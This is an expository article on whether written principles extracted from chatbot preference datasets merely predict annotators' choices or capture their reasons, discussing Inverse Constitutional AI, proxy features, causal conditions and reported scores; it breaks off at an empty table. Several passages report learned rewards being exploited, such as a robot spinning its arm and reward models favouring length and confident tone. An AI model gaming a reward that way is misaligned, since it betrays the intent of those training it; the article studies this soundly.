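# Reconstruction accuracy and causal faithfulness in natural-language explanations of datasets

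## Datasets of judgements and what an explanation of one can claim

Companies and researchers who build AI chatbots collect large datasets of human judgements. Most often, a person reads a question and two candidate answers and marks the better one, and a finished dataset can hold tens of thousands of these choices. In recent years, researchers have used language models, the systems behind the chatbots, to compress these datasets into a few written principles such as "choose the more concise response". They check the principles by giving them to a second model and counting how many of the original choices it reproduces. A high count means that the principles predict the choices, but people may have chosen for quite different reasons. Separate research on the faithfulness of explanations provides concepts and tests for distinguishing principles that only predict the choices from principles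 that also describe the reasons for them.

### What a label records and omits

Each entry in such a dataset is a preference pair, made up of a prompt, two responses and a label that marks which response the annotator (the person judging) chose. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one from HelpSteer2, a public dataset of judgements on chatbot answers. The prompt is the nonsense sentence "I have a flurk in my glooben!" The first response apologises for not speaking "whatever language that is" and asks the user to rephrase in English. The second, which the annotator chose, is more than twice as long. It offers help, picks out the two words it cannot interpret and asks for more context.

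The label records only that choice. Someone who sees only this might reasonably suppose that the annotator preferred the more detailed answer. Unusually, HelpSteer2's annotators also explained their choices, in about 100 words per pair on average, according to *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024). This annotator wrote about tone, saying that the first response seemed "a little snarky" and its request for English dismissive, while the second seemed more open and accommodating. Bell and colleagues point out that the guess about detail would have missed this reason completely.

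Other labels are hard to explain at all. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), a study that adds eye-tracking to preference judgements, includes a pair of responses to a user who wanted interesting flavourings for beef patties. One response suggests a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix. The other rambles about mayonnaise and asserts that people use it as a weapon. The annotator chose the mayonnaise response as the more helpful one. The annotator's gaze concentrated on the weapon remark, which suggests that the remark mattered but leaves open whether it amused the annotator, puzzled them or almost made them choose the other response.

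People want such data explained because AI developers use it to train and rank chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use preference pairs to train a reward model, which gives each response a numerical score, and then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score well. Other methods train the chatbot on the pairs directly. Preference pairs also provide a way to rank finished systems. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors vote between two models' answers, and the votes determine a leaderboard. The annotators' preferences, good or bad, therefore shape the chatbot or the ranking. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which annotators sometimes favoured assertive or grammatical answers over true ones. A developer would want to know about such a habit before training on the data. *What's In My Human Feedback?*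 (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) observes that a reward model can predict which response a person will prefer but gives no insight into why.

Both uses also assume that a label records what somebody wanted. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that labels often don't. They cite decades of behavioural research showing that people answer questions they have no opinion on, form preferences on the spot from cues in the context, and interpret the same question differently. If they are right, some labels have no settled reason for an explanation to recover.

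The way a dataset comes about sets a further limit. Movva and colleagues break the process into three factors, with $p$ for the prompt, $r_A$ and $r_B$ for the responses and $y$ for the label:

$$\Pr(p)\cdot\Pr(r_A, r_B \mid p)\cdot\Pr(y \mid r_A, r_B, p)$$

An explanation of the annotators' choices concerns the last factor, but the middle one, how the responses arise, determines which preferences the labels can reveal. If the two responses in each pair are either both secular or both traditional in the values they express, the labels cannot show which values the annotators prefer.

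### From labels to principles and back

A principle is one sentence offered as a reason for choices, and a constitution is a short list of principles offered as an explanation of a whole dataset. In Inverse Constitutional AI, the method of Findeis and colleagues, a language model reads a chosen and a rejected response and proposes brief rules that might account for the choice, each beginning "Select the response that". The method pools the proposals from many pairs and filters them down to a handful. A judge, which is a language model that reads two responses and picks one, then receives the constitution and pairs with their labels hidden. It is instructed to follow the rules where they apply and to pick at random where they do not. For the flurk pair, the first model might well propose "choose the more detailed response", and a judge with that rule would pick the second response, as the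 annotator did.

Reconstruction accuracy is the share of labels that this procedure gets right. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, give a definition that, for a set of $n$ pairs, amounts to

$$\text{reconstruction accuracy of } E=\frac{\text{number of pairs } i \text{ with } c_i=y_i}{n}$$

where $y_i$ is the annotator's label on pair $i$ and $c_i$ is the choice that $E$ makes on the same pair. $E$ stands for whatever turns the principles into choices. It can be a judge, or a fixed rule such as a majority vote among the principles. A judge that matches 130 labels out of 200 therefore scores 0.65. Tossing a coin would score about 0.5.

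The formula compares one set of choices with another. It does not include the properties of the responses or the annotator's thinking, so two quite different constitutions that lead to the same choices receive the same score.

### What a principle may be taken to mean

Suppose a constitution for HelpSteer2 includes "choose the more detailed response". A cautious reader will take this as a prediction that anyone who follows the rule will agree with the annotators more often than chance. The prediction holds for the flurk pair.

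Such a prediction is useful even if it explains nothing. Movva and colleagues remark that a model trained on annotators' choices can learn a feature even if it did not cause those choices. So a developer who finds that "choose the more verbose response" fits the data has reason for concern, whether or not any annotator cared about verbosity.

Most readers will also take the principle to mean that detail made a difference to the choices. A principle has feature-level faithfulness if it names a property of the responses that, if changed alone, would change the choices. Suppose someone trims the second flurk response to the length of the first while keeping its courtesy, and the annotator still picks it. Then detail did not drive the choice, and the principle predicted the label only because the more courteous response was also more detailed. Detail is then a proxy feature, a property that predicts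 choices only because it occurs together with the property that drives them.

Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) give an everyday example of this in *From Weights to Words*. A student chooses Brown University over Penn State. The rule "choose the name that comes earlier in the alphabet" predicts this choice correctly, but anyone who knows about students will credit the small classes and the liberal arts focus. People dismiss the alphabetical explanation without noticing. The standard statistical model behind reward models lacks this background knowledge and treats every difference between the options as an equally plausible contributor to the choice.

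If the annotator instead switches to the other response after seeing the trimmed one, then detail did affect the choice, and the principle is faithful at the level of features. But the annotator may not have thought about detail at all. The extra sentences may have made the reply seem considerate, and the annotator may have weighed that instead. In that case the principle lacks reason-level faithfulness, which requires it to name a consideration the annotator used.

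This gap has a basis in the psychology of judgement. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) builds on the lens model, a theory from the 1950s in which people cannot observe a quality such as informativeness directly and must infer it from cues. With chatbot answers, the cues include length, formatting and wording. The cues influence the judgement, but the person perceives the quality and reports that if asked. "Choose the more detailed response" and "choose the more considerate response" could therefore both be correct about the flurk pair, the first as an account of what in the text made the difference and the second of what the annotator had in mind. Someone who wants to know what annotators value needs the second account. A developer who wants to know what a chatbot will learn to write more of needs the first, because knowing that annotators value considerateness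 does not show which words produce that impression.

Findeis and colleagues state that a constitution generated by their method cannot be claimed to reconstruct an individual's true reasoning process, and their software displays a warning to that effect whenever it generates one.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

The word "faithfulness" comes from research on explaining AI models. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, are the usual source for the distinction between faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning process behind a decision, and plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. A system that learns to write explanations by imitating human ones will produce plausible text that may not be faithful. They worry about a court that receives a model's forecast of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with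 an explanation, and assumes the explanation describes the model's actual reasoning. They conclude that people's opinions of an explanation cannot be evidence of its faithfulness, because anyone able to tell whether it was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, give an example of a plausible but unfaithful explanation. They asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified for a nursing job. Over 100 trials, the model picked the woman 74% of the time, citing skills, personal traits and age. When they swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it picked the woman, who was now the 54-year-old, 70% of the time. Each explanation read sensibly by itself, but none mentioned gender in either version. Matton and colleagues consider an explanation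 faithful to the extent that the concepts it presents as influential are the ones that shift the model's answers when changed, which is faithfulness at the level of features.

When an explanation can be used to make decisions, its fidelity is the degree to which those decisions match the original ones. A constitution applied by a judge is an explanation of this sort, and reconstruction accuracy is its fidelity. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that using fidelity to measure faithfulness assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Half of this assumption is fairly safe. If the constitution leads to different choices from the annotators', it does not capture something in their process. People rely on the other half, that the same choices imply the same reasoning, when they read high reconstruction accuracy as a discovery of the annotators'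 reasons. The alphabet rule for choosing a university shows that this half can fail.

Any explanation shorter than the process it describes loses information, so Jacovi and Goldberg recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, which may vary between tasks or between regions of the same task. A five-line constitution, for example, might be faithful enough for requests for advice but misleading for political questions. Researchers do not yet agree on how to measure this degree. A recent thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, because researchers rely on proxies with different assumptions and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models. Human annotators are also harder to test than models, because a researcher can put an altered question to a model as often as the budget allows,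 but the people who labelled an old dataset are usually no longer available.

### How researchers test the claims

A predictive test checks whether an explanation reproduces the labels on data as they were collected, usually scored by reconstruction accuracy. It tests whether the principles predict the choices, and an explanation based on a proxy feature can pass it.

A counterfactual prediction test checks whether an explanation lets a reader predict a model's answers on deliberately changed inputs. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model whose answer is that eagles can fly and whose explanation is that all birds can. A reader would then expect the same answer for penguins. The test is indirect evidence about feature-level faithfulness, because a principle that names the wrong feature should lead the reader to wrong predictions on inputs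 where that feature and the real cause no longer occur together.

An intervention test changes the named feature, collects new judgements and measures the difference. For reward models, *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) defines that difference as the average change in score when one attribute goes from absent to present and everything else stays fixed. An intervention test addresses feature-level faithfulness directly. It also avoids the error of comparing existing responses with and without the feature, which may differ in other ways too. Negative reviews, for example, may also contain more typing errors.

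All of these tests use only the annotators' choices, so testing reason-level faithfulness requires some record of what the annotator was thinking, such as the written justifications in HelpSteer2. But Chen, Zheng and Zhu cite the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who argued in 1977 that people have limited access to the causes of their own judgements and explain them with theories about what ought to have mattered. The annotator who called the first flurk response snarky may have been reporting what caused the choice, or may have found a good reason for it afterwards.

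## Why a rule can reproduce choices it did not cause

Suppose annotators compare 100 pairs of responses and always choose the more thorough one, which is also the longer one in 80 of the pairs. A judge then applies two candidate principles to the pairs without seeing the labels. It measures length exactly, so "choose the longer response" reproduces 80 of the 100 labels. Thoroughness is harder to recognise, and the judge identifies the more thorough response in only 75 pairs. "Choose the more thorough response" therefore reproduces 75 labels, even though it is the rule the annotators followed.

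The principle "choose the longer response" has the highest reconstruction accuracy. But the annotators would make the same choices even if the rejected responses were padded with filler until they were the longer ones. Length is therefore a proxy feature, and the principle has no feature-level faithfulness.

Adding the true rule to the constitution does not help. If the judge errs equally often on both kinds of pair, the 100 pairs divide as follows:

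| | Annotators chose the longer response | Annotators chose the shorter response | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge right about thoroughness | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| Judge wrong about thoroughness | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The two rules give different answers on 35 pairs, and the length rule matches the annotators' choice on 20 of them. A judge given both rules scores highest, at 80, by always following length. A procedure that keeps only the rules that improve the score would discard the true one.

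More data does not help either, because it makes the wrong ranking more certain. In samples of 100 pairs from a large dataset with these proportions, the true rule would come out ahead by chance about one time in five. In samples of 10,000 pairs, it would almost never do so.

In general, let $q$ be the share of pairs in which the more thorough response is also the longer one, and $a$ the judge's accuracy at recognising thoroughness. The length rule scores $q$ and the true rule scores $a$, so the length rule wins whenever $q>a$. The value of $q$ depends on how chatbots write and $a$ depends on the judge, so neither measures any effect of length on the annotators. With a judge that recognised thoroughness perfectly, the true rule would win 100 to 80. But the scores alone do not show whether a rule did badly because the annotators ignored it or because the judge could not apply it.

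### Formulas for clinicians' judgements

Psychologists encountered this problem when they began to fit formulas to clinicians' judgements. Hoffman's *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* (1960) describes two raters who estimated the intelligence of 100 people from nine pieces of information per person. A weighted sum of the nine items correlated .948 with one rater's estimates and .829 with the other's. No formula could do much better than .948 for the first rater, whose own estimates varied somewhat when the rater repeated the task.

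Each rater also divided 100 points among the nine items to show how much each item had counted. The formula reproduced one rater's judgments almost perfectly, but that rater's points matched the formula's weights less well than the other rater's did. Two people are too few to establish a trend, but they show that a closer fit does not always mean closer agreement with the person's own account.

Hoffman argued that even perfect prediction would not mean that anyone had "discovered" the mental process. Suppose that this formula predicts a rater's judgements from two positive scores, $X$ and $Y$:

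$$J'=X+Y$$

Then this one predicts them equally well, because the expression under the root is $(X+Y)^2$:

$$J'=\sqrt{X^2+Y^2+2XY}$$

If the formulas are read as descriptions of what the rater does, they differ greatly, but no collection of judgements could favour either one. Hoffman called a model that accounts for what a person decides but leaves open how a "paramorphic representation" of judgement. The term comes from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite are both calcium carbonate and have the same chemical formula, but their crystals have different structures, and mineralogists call calcite a paramorph of aragonite. Hoffman accepted that the model leaves the process open because, on this view, a scientific model need not resemble anything inside the person.

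The same paper considers a proxy feature. A rater estimates intelligence from a school rating and ignores the father's IQ, which is also on the page and correlates with the school rating. Could the father's IQ still receive weight in the formula? Hoffman shows that it could not, as long as the formula also includes the school rating. The calculation carries over to length and thoroughness. Give each pair a value of $+1$ or $-1$ for which response is longer, which is more thorough and which the annotators chose. Length then correlates .6 with the choices and .6 with thoroughness, while thoroughness correlates perfectly with the choices. With both features in the formula, the weight on length is

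$$\beta_{\text{length}}=\frac{0.6-(1\times 0.6)}{1-0.6^2}=0$$

The proof assumes that the formula uses the same values that the rater perceived. Hoffman's experiments met this condition because Hoffman put into the formula the numbers that the rater had seen. Preference datasets do not meet it, because nobody has a number for how thorough a response seemed to the annotator, only a judge's estimate. In the table above, which uses such an estimate, annotators chose the response that the judge considered more thorough in 92% of the 65 pairs where it was also longer, but in 43% of the 35 pairs where it was shorter. A researcher who controlled for thoroughness in this way would still conclude that being longer more than doubles a response's chance of being chosen.

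People's descriptions of their own methods do not always predict their judgments better than a simple formula does. In one of Hoffman's cases, a psychologist rated sociability from eight personality scores and explained in detail how the scores worked together, with certain pairs counting only when both scores were extreme. A formula built from this account correlated .88 with the psychologist's ratings, while a plain weighted sum correlated .91. Hoffman suggests that people may like to think of themselves as more complex than they are. But given the argument about equivalent formulas, the weighted sum's small advantage cannot show that the psychologist was adding the scores.

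Researchers continued to model judgements with weighted sums. According to *Clinical Judgment Analysis*, linear regression has proved adequate for modelling most situations in which doctors make judgements. *Man vs Model of Man* found that, on one diagnostic task, formulas fitted to clinicians' judgements were generally more accurate than the clinicians themselves. But the formulas worked well partly because the exact weights hardly mattered. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* gives an example from graduate admissions. Three measures of each applicant, weighted equally, correlated .48 with the faculty's later ratings of the students, while the admissions committee's own judgements correlated .19. If equal weights predict this well, good prediction is weak evidence for any particular set of weights.

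The form of the formula was also open to question. Much of the research used one dataset, in which clinicians diagnosed mental disorder from personality profiles. *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment* reanalysed this dataset with formulas that account for the scatter of scores within a profile, and these formulas fitted better than the weighted sum. Earlier researchers had missed this because they had no good nonlinear formula to try.

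### Many explanations with nearly the same score

Hoffman's two formulas agree exactly because they are the same function written in two ways. Researchers more often face formulas that differ in substance but predict almost equally well. Breiman (2001) named this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which four witnesses to a crime report the same facts but give very different accounts of what happened. Suppose a statistician has 30 variables and wants the best equation that uses five. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and usually many of the resulting equations have errors within 1% of the lowest. Breiman illustrates this with three equations. Only one variable appears in more than one of them, and its weight is −0.6 in one equation and −13.2 in another.

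Small random differences in data or training can determine which explanation a researcher ends up with. When Breiman removed a random 2–3% of the data and refitted a decision tree, the new tree could look quite different but have almost the same error. When a small neural network was trained 100 times from different random starting points, it reached 32 distinct solutions with about equal error. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, concludes that people who fit models to data cannot determine which model generated the data.

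The effect appears even in simple cases. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, generated 10,000 credit scores from a known formula with four independent factors, trained five accurate models on them, and used a standard method to calculate how much each factor contributed to each model's predictions. In the true formula, the share of available credit in use matters slightly more than past delinquencies, but in two of the five models, past delinquencies contributed more. The differences were modest, but independent factors are easier to tell apart. In chatbot responses, length, detail, formatting and tone tend to occur together, so many more rival explanations are possible.

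The Rashomon effect also occurs in constitutions. Clifford and colleagues report that different ways of extracting principles can produce constitutions that reconstruct a dataset equally well but differ substantially in content. Findeis and colleagues warn that when several explanations fit a demographic group's preferences, a malicious person could pick the most insulting one and present it as a finding.

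Equally good explanations need not remain equally good on other data. Li proves this for any explanation that is systematically wrong in some region. Let $L$ be average error, $f_E$ the explanation and $f_W$ the true process, with errors that differ by at most $\varepsilon_0$ on the original data. Suppose that the explanation's error exceeds the true process's by at least $\delta$ on average within a region $A$. If a new dataset $\tilde P$ takes a share $\lambda$ of its cases from $A$ and the rest from the original data, then

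$$L(f_E,\tilde P)-L(f_W,\tilde P)\ \ge\ \lambda\delta-\varepsilon_0$$

In the length example, $A$ is the set of pairs in which the more thorough response is shorter. If half of the new pairs come from $A$ and half from the original mixture, the length rule's accuracy falls from 80% to 40%, while the accuracy of the judge with the true rule stays at 75%.

Li recommends collecting and combining many explanations of similar quality, which made predictions more accurate and more stable in Li's experiments. Breiman also recommends combining models. But combining explanations helps show why annotators chose as they did only if the explanations contain different errors. If ten explanations all give thoroughness as the reason when annotators actually chose by length, combining them will not correct the error.

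### Proxies, missing features and features that never vary

Early research on robots showed how much harm a wrong explanation can do even when it fits the data well. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons between simulated robot movements. A known reward function generated the labels, so the correct explanation was known. The researchers then trained one robot to maximise the learned reward and another to maximise the true one.

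| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on unseen pairs | Success of robot trained on learned reward | Success of robot trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The robot that was meant to reach for a target folded its arm and spun instead. Fast movement went with slightly higher reward in the training data, and spinning took the robot to speeds that the comparisons had never covered. The feeding robot shows that even a relevant feature can mislead. The spoon approached the patient's mouth from the front in nearly all the training examples, so the reward model learned to favour a lower signed distance between spoon and mouth instead of a smaller absolute distance. The two distances are equal in front of the face, but the signed distance becomes negative behind the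 head, so the learned reward kept rising as the spoon moved there.

Tien and colleagues also tested what happens when the reward model cannot observe an important feature. A feeding robot trained on the learned reward succeeded 97% of the time when the reward model had full information, in a more favourable setting than the one in the table. When they hid the position of the food from the reward model, success fell to 4%. The robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. The reward model had put too much weight on the features it could observe.

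A constitution omits a feature whenever the language model that generates candidate principles does not propose it. If no candidate mentions thoroughness, the list contains no better principle than "choose the longer response", and the constitution attributes the influence of thoroughness to length. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias.

Sometimes the collected pairs cannot separate two features. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, built simulated tasks in which a robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. In each task's training data, the larger cube always had the same colour, so colour predicted the preferred movement as well as size did. When the task was picking up a red cube, a standard reward model scored 98% on pairs like those in training and 54% after the researchers swapped the colours.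 With camera images as input, it fell from 83% to 17%, which suggests that it was mostly following colour. A perfect correlation does not always lead to this mistake, since the model without images still scored 99% after the swap when the task was pushing the cube.

Hwang and colleagues remedied this by attaching a reason, "the cube is larger", to each preference and training a model on two tasks with opposite colours. On the colour-swapped picking task it reached 82%, against 60% for a model trained on the same tasks without reasons. When the researchers doubled the number of comparisons, the model with reasons rose to 91%, while the one without barely improved. A program wrote these reasons and they were always correct, but the reasons people give may not be.

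The labels do not record a preference for features that never vary within a pair, as with the pairs whose responses were both secular or both traditional. The prompt is such a feature, because both responses share it. If a prompt makes all answers more or less welcome, that effect cancels when annotators compare two of them. But the prompt can also change which features people want. An annotator might prefer short summaries but long stories, and a dataset of mostly summaries would then yield "choose the more concise response" as if it were a general preference.

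### When an association does identify an effect

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, set out the conditions under which an association in the data does equal a causal effect, using the framework that statisticians apply to medical trials. They treat each prompt with its two responses as a treatment and the label as its outcome. Every annotator has a potential label $L(x;y,y')$ for every prompt $x$ and pair of responses $y,y'$, which is the choice that person would make if shown them. The dataset contains this label only for the texts the person saw.

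They need three conditions. Consistency means that the recorded label is the one the annotator would give to those texts. Unconfoundedness means that the annotators' potential labels are independent of which texts they happened to receive. Positivity, also called overlap, means that every combination of texts had some chance of appearing. Together these conditions give

$$\mathbb{E}[L(x;y,y')]=\mathbb{E}[L\mid X=x,\,Y=y,\,Y'=y']$$

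The left side is the average label these texts would get if annotators in general judged them. The right side is the average label from the annotators who did judge them, which a researcher can calculate.

No dataset contains every possible text, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar replace texts with their features. The features must capture everything in the texts that affects the annotators' preferences, a condition they call latent sufficiency, and every combination of features must have some chance of occurring. A researcher can then predict the label on a new pair from the labels on pairs with the same features. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also define the effect of a single feature as the probability that an annotator picks a response with the feature over one without it when the two are otherwise alike, averaged over the values of the other features. This probability is 0.5 for a feature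 with no effect. A principle must get this probability right to have feature-level faithfulness.

The length example has the necessary overlap, because the more thorough response is shorter in 20 of the 100 pairs. The annotators chose the more thorough response in every pair, so a researcher who knew which responses were more thorough could see that length made no difference. The example fails sufficiency because the researcher has only the judge's estimates of thoroughness.

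A dataset can also have too little overlap to be useful. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar took responses already scored for truthfulness and instruction-following, and generated preference labels with a fixed formula that gave truthfulness a weight of one quarter and instruction-following three quarters. They trained reward models on sets of 15,000 pairs, varying how strongly the two scores were correlated in each set. They then tested each model on pairs similar to its training data and on pairs in which the two scores favoured different responses.

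| Correlation in training pairs | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy where the qualities conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The ordinary test score hardly changes, while accuracy on the conflicting pairs drops by almost seven points. Only conflicting pairs show how much each quality counts, and they become rarer as the correlation rises. The paper's formula for normally distributed scores puts them at half of the data when the correlation is zero but only about 14% when it is 0.9. The correlation in the full UltraFeedback dataset is 0.63, so correlated qualities are ordinary in preference data. With unlimited data, the models could still have learned the right weights, since some conflicting pairs always remained.

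Confounding is harder to repair because it comes from the people rather than the texts. On services such as Chatbot Arena, users write the prompts and then judge the answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar imagine medical experts who ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon and like them. Jargon then predicts preference in the data, though laypeople might well reject the same answers. The experts' background affects both which answers they see and which they choose. Explaining the whole dataset by a preference for technical language would attribute the experts' taste to everyone.

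The two researchers simulated this with a dataset in which some prompts request help and others try to provoke harmful answers. Each simulated labeller cared about either helpfulness or harmlessness. When labellers received both kinds of prompt equally often, a basic reward model that was given each labeller's aim scored 60.9% on pairs where the prompt suited the aim and 60.0% on pairs where it did not. When every labeller saw only prompts that suited their aim, as in the original dataset, the scores were 64.1% and 54.9%. Confounding raised the score on ordinary test data but lowered it when the model had to predict labellers' choices on the other kind of prompt. A more elaborate model, designed to ignore the type of prompt, did better at intermediate levels of confounding, but it also failed, at 53.5%, when labellers saw only prompts that suited their aim.

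An association between a feature and annotators' choices therefore identifies the feature's effect if the labels are genuine, nothing about the annotators influences both the texts they see and their choices, the analysis includes every feature that matters, and those features vary independently enough to compare. If the annotators' aims influence the texts, researchers can still identify the effect by comparing annotators who share the same aims, provided that those aims are known and each group saw the full range of texts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar add that these conditions are sufficient but not strictly necessary, and that data from several settings may allow weaker ones. They recommend assigning prompts at random, asking annotators for their reasons and generating pairs that differ in only one feature.

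### Prediction as a tool for auditing data

Some uses of a constitution do not require knowing why annotators chose as they did. Findeis and colleagues argue that a harmful principle that fits the data matters even if no annotator followed it, because the data can be interpreted as endorsing it, and a reward model may learn the same principle and encode it somewhere in its millions of parameters. In their experiments, some constitutions for AlpacaEval, a set of human judgements on chatbot answers, included principles that favour verbose or redundant responses. The annotators probably did not consciously follow such a rule, but Findeis and colleagues think the fit may justify examining the data more closely and possibly cleaning them.

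*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes reward models that exploit length, bullet points and a confident tone because these go together with high ratings. The spinning robot arm example shows that optimisation can exploit even a slight correlation to an extreme. If the rule "choose the longer response" fits the choices well, that is therefore a reason to check whether the reward model favours padding. A rule that predicts well is also enough for someone who wants to label more pairs of the same kind cheaply.

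But the fit is only a reason to check whether the reward model has learned to reward length. The model may instead detect thoroughness better than the judge does, or use some other proxy that no principle mentions. Hwang and colleagues' pushing task shows that a model can ignore a perfectly correlated distractor. A developer can test a particular reward model by changing the length of responses and observing the scores.

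The right repair also depends on what caused the choices. Suppose the developer infers that the annotators have a length bias because length predicts their choices, and deletes the pairs in which the longer response won. In the example, this leaves 20 pairs, all won by the shorter response, so the cleaned data favour brevity. Keeping those 20 pairs and 20 of the other 80 would be better, because length would then predict nothing and thoroughness would still decide every pair.

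A dataset may be unsafe even if its constitution contains no harmful principles. Findeis and colleagues say that their method is very unlikely to find every harmful bias, because many different constitutions can fit the same data and each run produces only one. More prominent biases will appear more reliably.

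## How well extracted principles reproduce annotations

Findeis and colleagues report that constitutions from Inverse Constitutional AI reproduce 61% to 94% of human labels. The highest scores are the least informative because they were measured on a few labels already used to extract the principles. To interpret any of the scores, readers need to know how many pairs the test used and how well the same judge does without principles.

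### The steps of Inverse Constitutional AI

The method looks for the constitution with the highest reconstruction accuracy among those with at most a fixed number of principles, five in most experiments. It can't try every possible list of five sentences, so it approximates the best one in five steps.

The method first has a language model propose several rules of at most ten words for each labelled pair. Findeis and colleagues use two prompts for this. One asks for the rules that most likely explain the choice. The other tells the model that the selection was meant to find bad samples, and asks for rules that name a fault. They added the second prompt because a single prompt rarely produced both kinds of rule. Its claim about bad samples is false for datasets in which people picked the better answer, and it affects the wording of the final constitution. An annotator who liked a long answer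 might call it thorough, but this prompt leads to rules like "Select the response that is overly verbose and repetitive".

Many of the candidate rules are nearly identical. In the second step, an embedding model turns each rule into a list of numbers, so that rules with similar meanings get similar lists, and a clustering algorithm groups them. The third step keeps one rule from each group at random, so it can discard a well-worded rule without testing it.

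The fourth step tests the remaining rules. A judge reads each pair together with a batch of rules and reports, for each rule, which response it selects or that it does not apply. A rule's relevance is the share of pairs to which it applies, and its accuracy is the share of those pairs on which it selects the annotator's choice. The last step discards rules that apply to fewer than 10% of the pairs and rules that do not help, then ranks the rest by the number of correct selections minus the number of incorrect ones. For $N$ pairs, relevance $\rho$ and accuracy $a$, that difference is

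$$N\rho\,(2a-1)$$

The constitution usually consists of the five rules with the largest difference, so a rule that applies to nearly every pair can outrank a more accurate rule that applies to few.

### Scores on human judgements

Findeis and colleagues applied the method to three collections of human judgements. In AlpacaEval, four people judged each of 648 pairs. Findeis and colleagues took the majority vote as the label, extracted principles from 65 pairs and tested them on 65 others. For Chatbot Arena, they wrote a separate three-principle constitution for each of two users. PRISM is a collection of conversations about values and controversial topics, with judgements from 1,396 people. Its creators had noticed that people born in one region ranked the model Mistral-7b unusually high, while people born in another ranked Llama-2-7b unusually low. Findeis and colleagues wrote a constitution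 for each group to find out why.

The table gives averages over six runs, with GPT-4o as the judge. Without a constitution, the judge picks the response it considers better.

| Labels | Pairs for extraction | Pairs for testing | Judge without constitution | Judge with constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, majority vote | 65 | 65 new pairs | 72.6% | 68.5% |
| Chatbot Arena, one user | 12 | the same 12 | 83.3% | 93.1% |
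| Chatbot Arena, another user | 9 | the same 9 | 88.9% | 94.4% |
| PRISM, group that favours Mistral-7b | 30 | the same 30 | 58.3% | 77.2% |
| PRISM, group that dislikes Llama-2-7b | 80 | the same 80 | 57.1% | 61.5% |

Only the AlpacaEval test used held-out pairs, which played no part in extracting the principles. On those pairs, the constitution slightly lowered GPT-4o's agreement with the annotators. Findeis and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o relied on the five short rules at the expense of its broader knowledge of what people prefer. The older GPT-3.5-Turbo's agreement rose from 64.9% to 67.4% with the constitutions. Differences of this size are hard to interpret with 65 test pairs, since an accuracy of 70% on that many has a standard error of almost six percentage points. The judges also agreed with the annotators so often beforehand that a constitution could add little. Findeis and colleagues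 acknowledge this and consider reconstruction accuracy most useful for preferences that the judge does not already follow.

The best AlpacaEval constitution starts with "Select the response that includes redundant information". In a later test on all 648 pairs, with a smaller model as judge, an almost identical rule applied to about 47 pairs and agreed with the annotators on only 45% of those. The rule had apparently entered the constitution because it happened to fit 65 pairs as one judge interpreted them.

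The percentage gains for the two Chatbot Arena users amount to few labels, since on average the constitutions reproduced about one more label out of 12 for one user and half a label more out of nine for the other. The first user's best constitution includes rules favoring responses that avoid anachronistic errors and responses that give context about the word "plagiarism". The prompt for this experiment asked for specific rules, and these look like descriptions of single conversations. Findeis and colleagues consider overfitting acceptable here because they want to explain these particular labels rather than predict others, but a rule that covers only one conversation restates the label more than it explains it.

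The PRISM result for the first group looks stronger. The judge's agreement rose by 19 points, and the constitutions repeatedly include rules favoring concise answers, so Findeis and colleagues conclude that this group appears to prefer concision. However, they had selected only pairs in which someone from the group chose Mistral-7b's response over another model's. Any rule that picks out Mistral-7b's style would reproduce these labels, whatever the group liked about the responses. If Mistral-7b's answers were shorter than the other models', "choose the concise response" would score well even if people chose Mistral-7b's answers for their frankness. The excluded pairs, in which the group rejected Mistral-7b's response, could help to separate the two explanations.

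When the judge applied the first group's constitutions to the second group's pairs, it matched only 37.9% of the labels. The groups may want different things, but the two sets of pairs also involve different models, so the same people might have produced both patterns.

### Biases that fit the data

Findeis and colleagues used much larger samples to look for biases. They generated 400 candidate principles from 1,000 pairs, half from PRISM and half from Chatbot Arena, and manually selected those that might indicate a problem. GPT-4o-mini then applied these to more than 13,000 pairs. Each cell below gives a principle's accuracy, followed by its relevance in brackets.

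| "Select the response that..." | PRISM (7,490 pairs) | Chatbot Arena (5,115 pairs) | AlpacaEval (648 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
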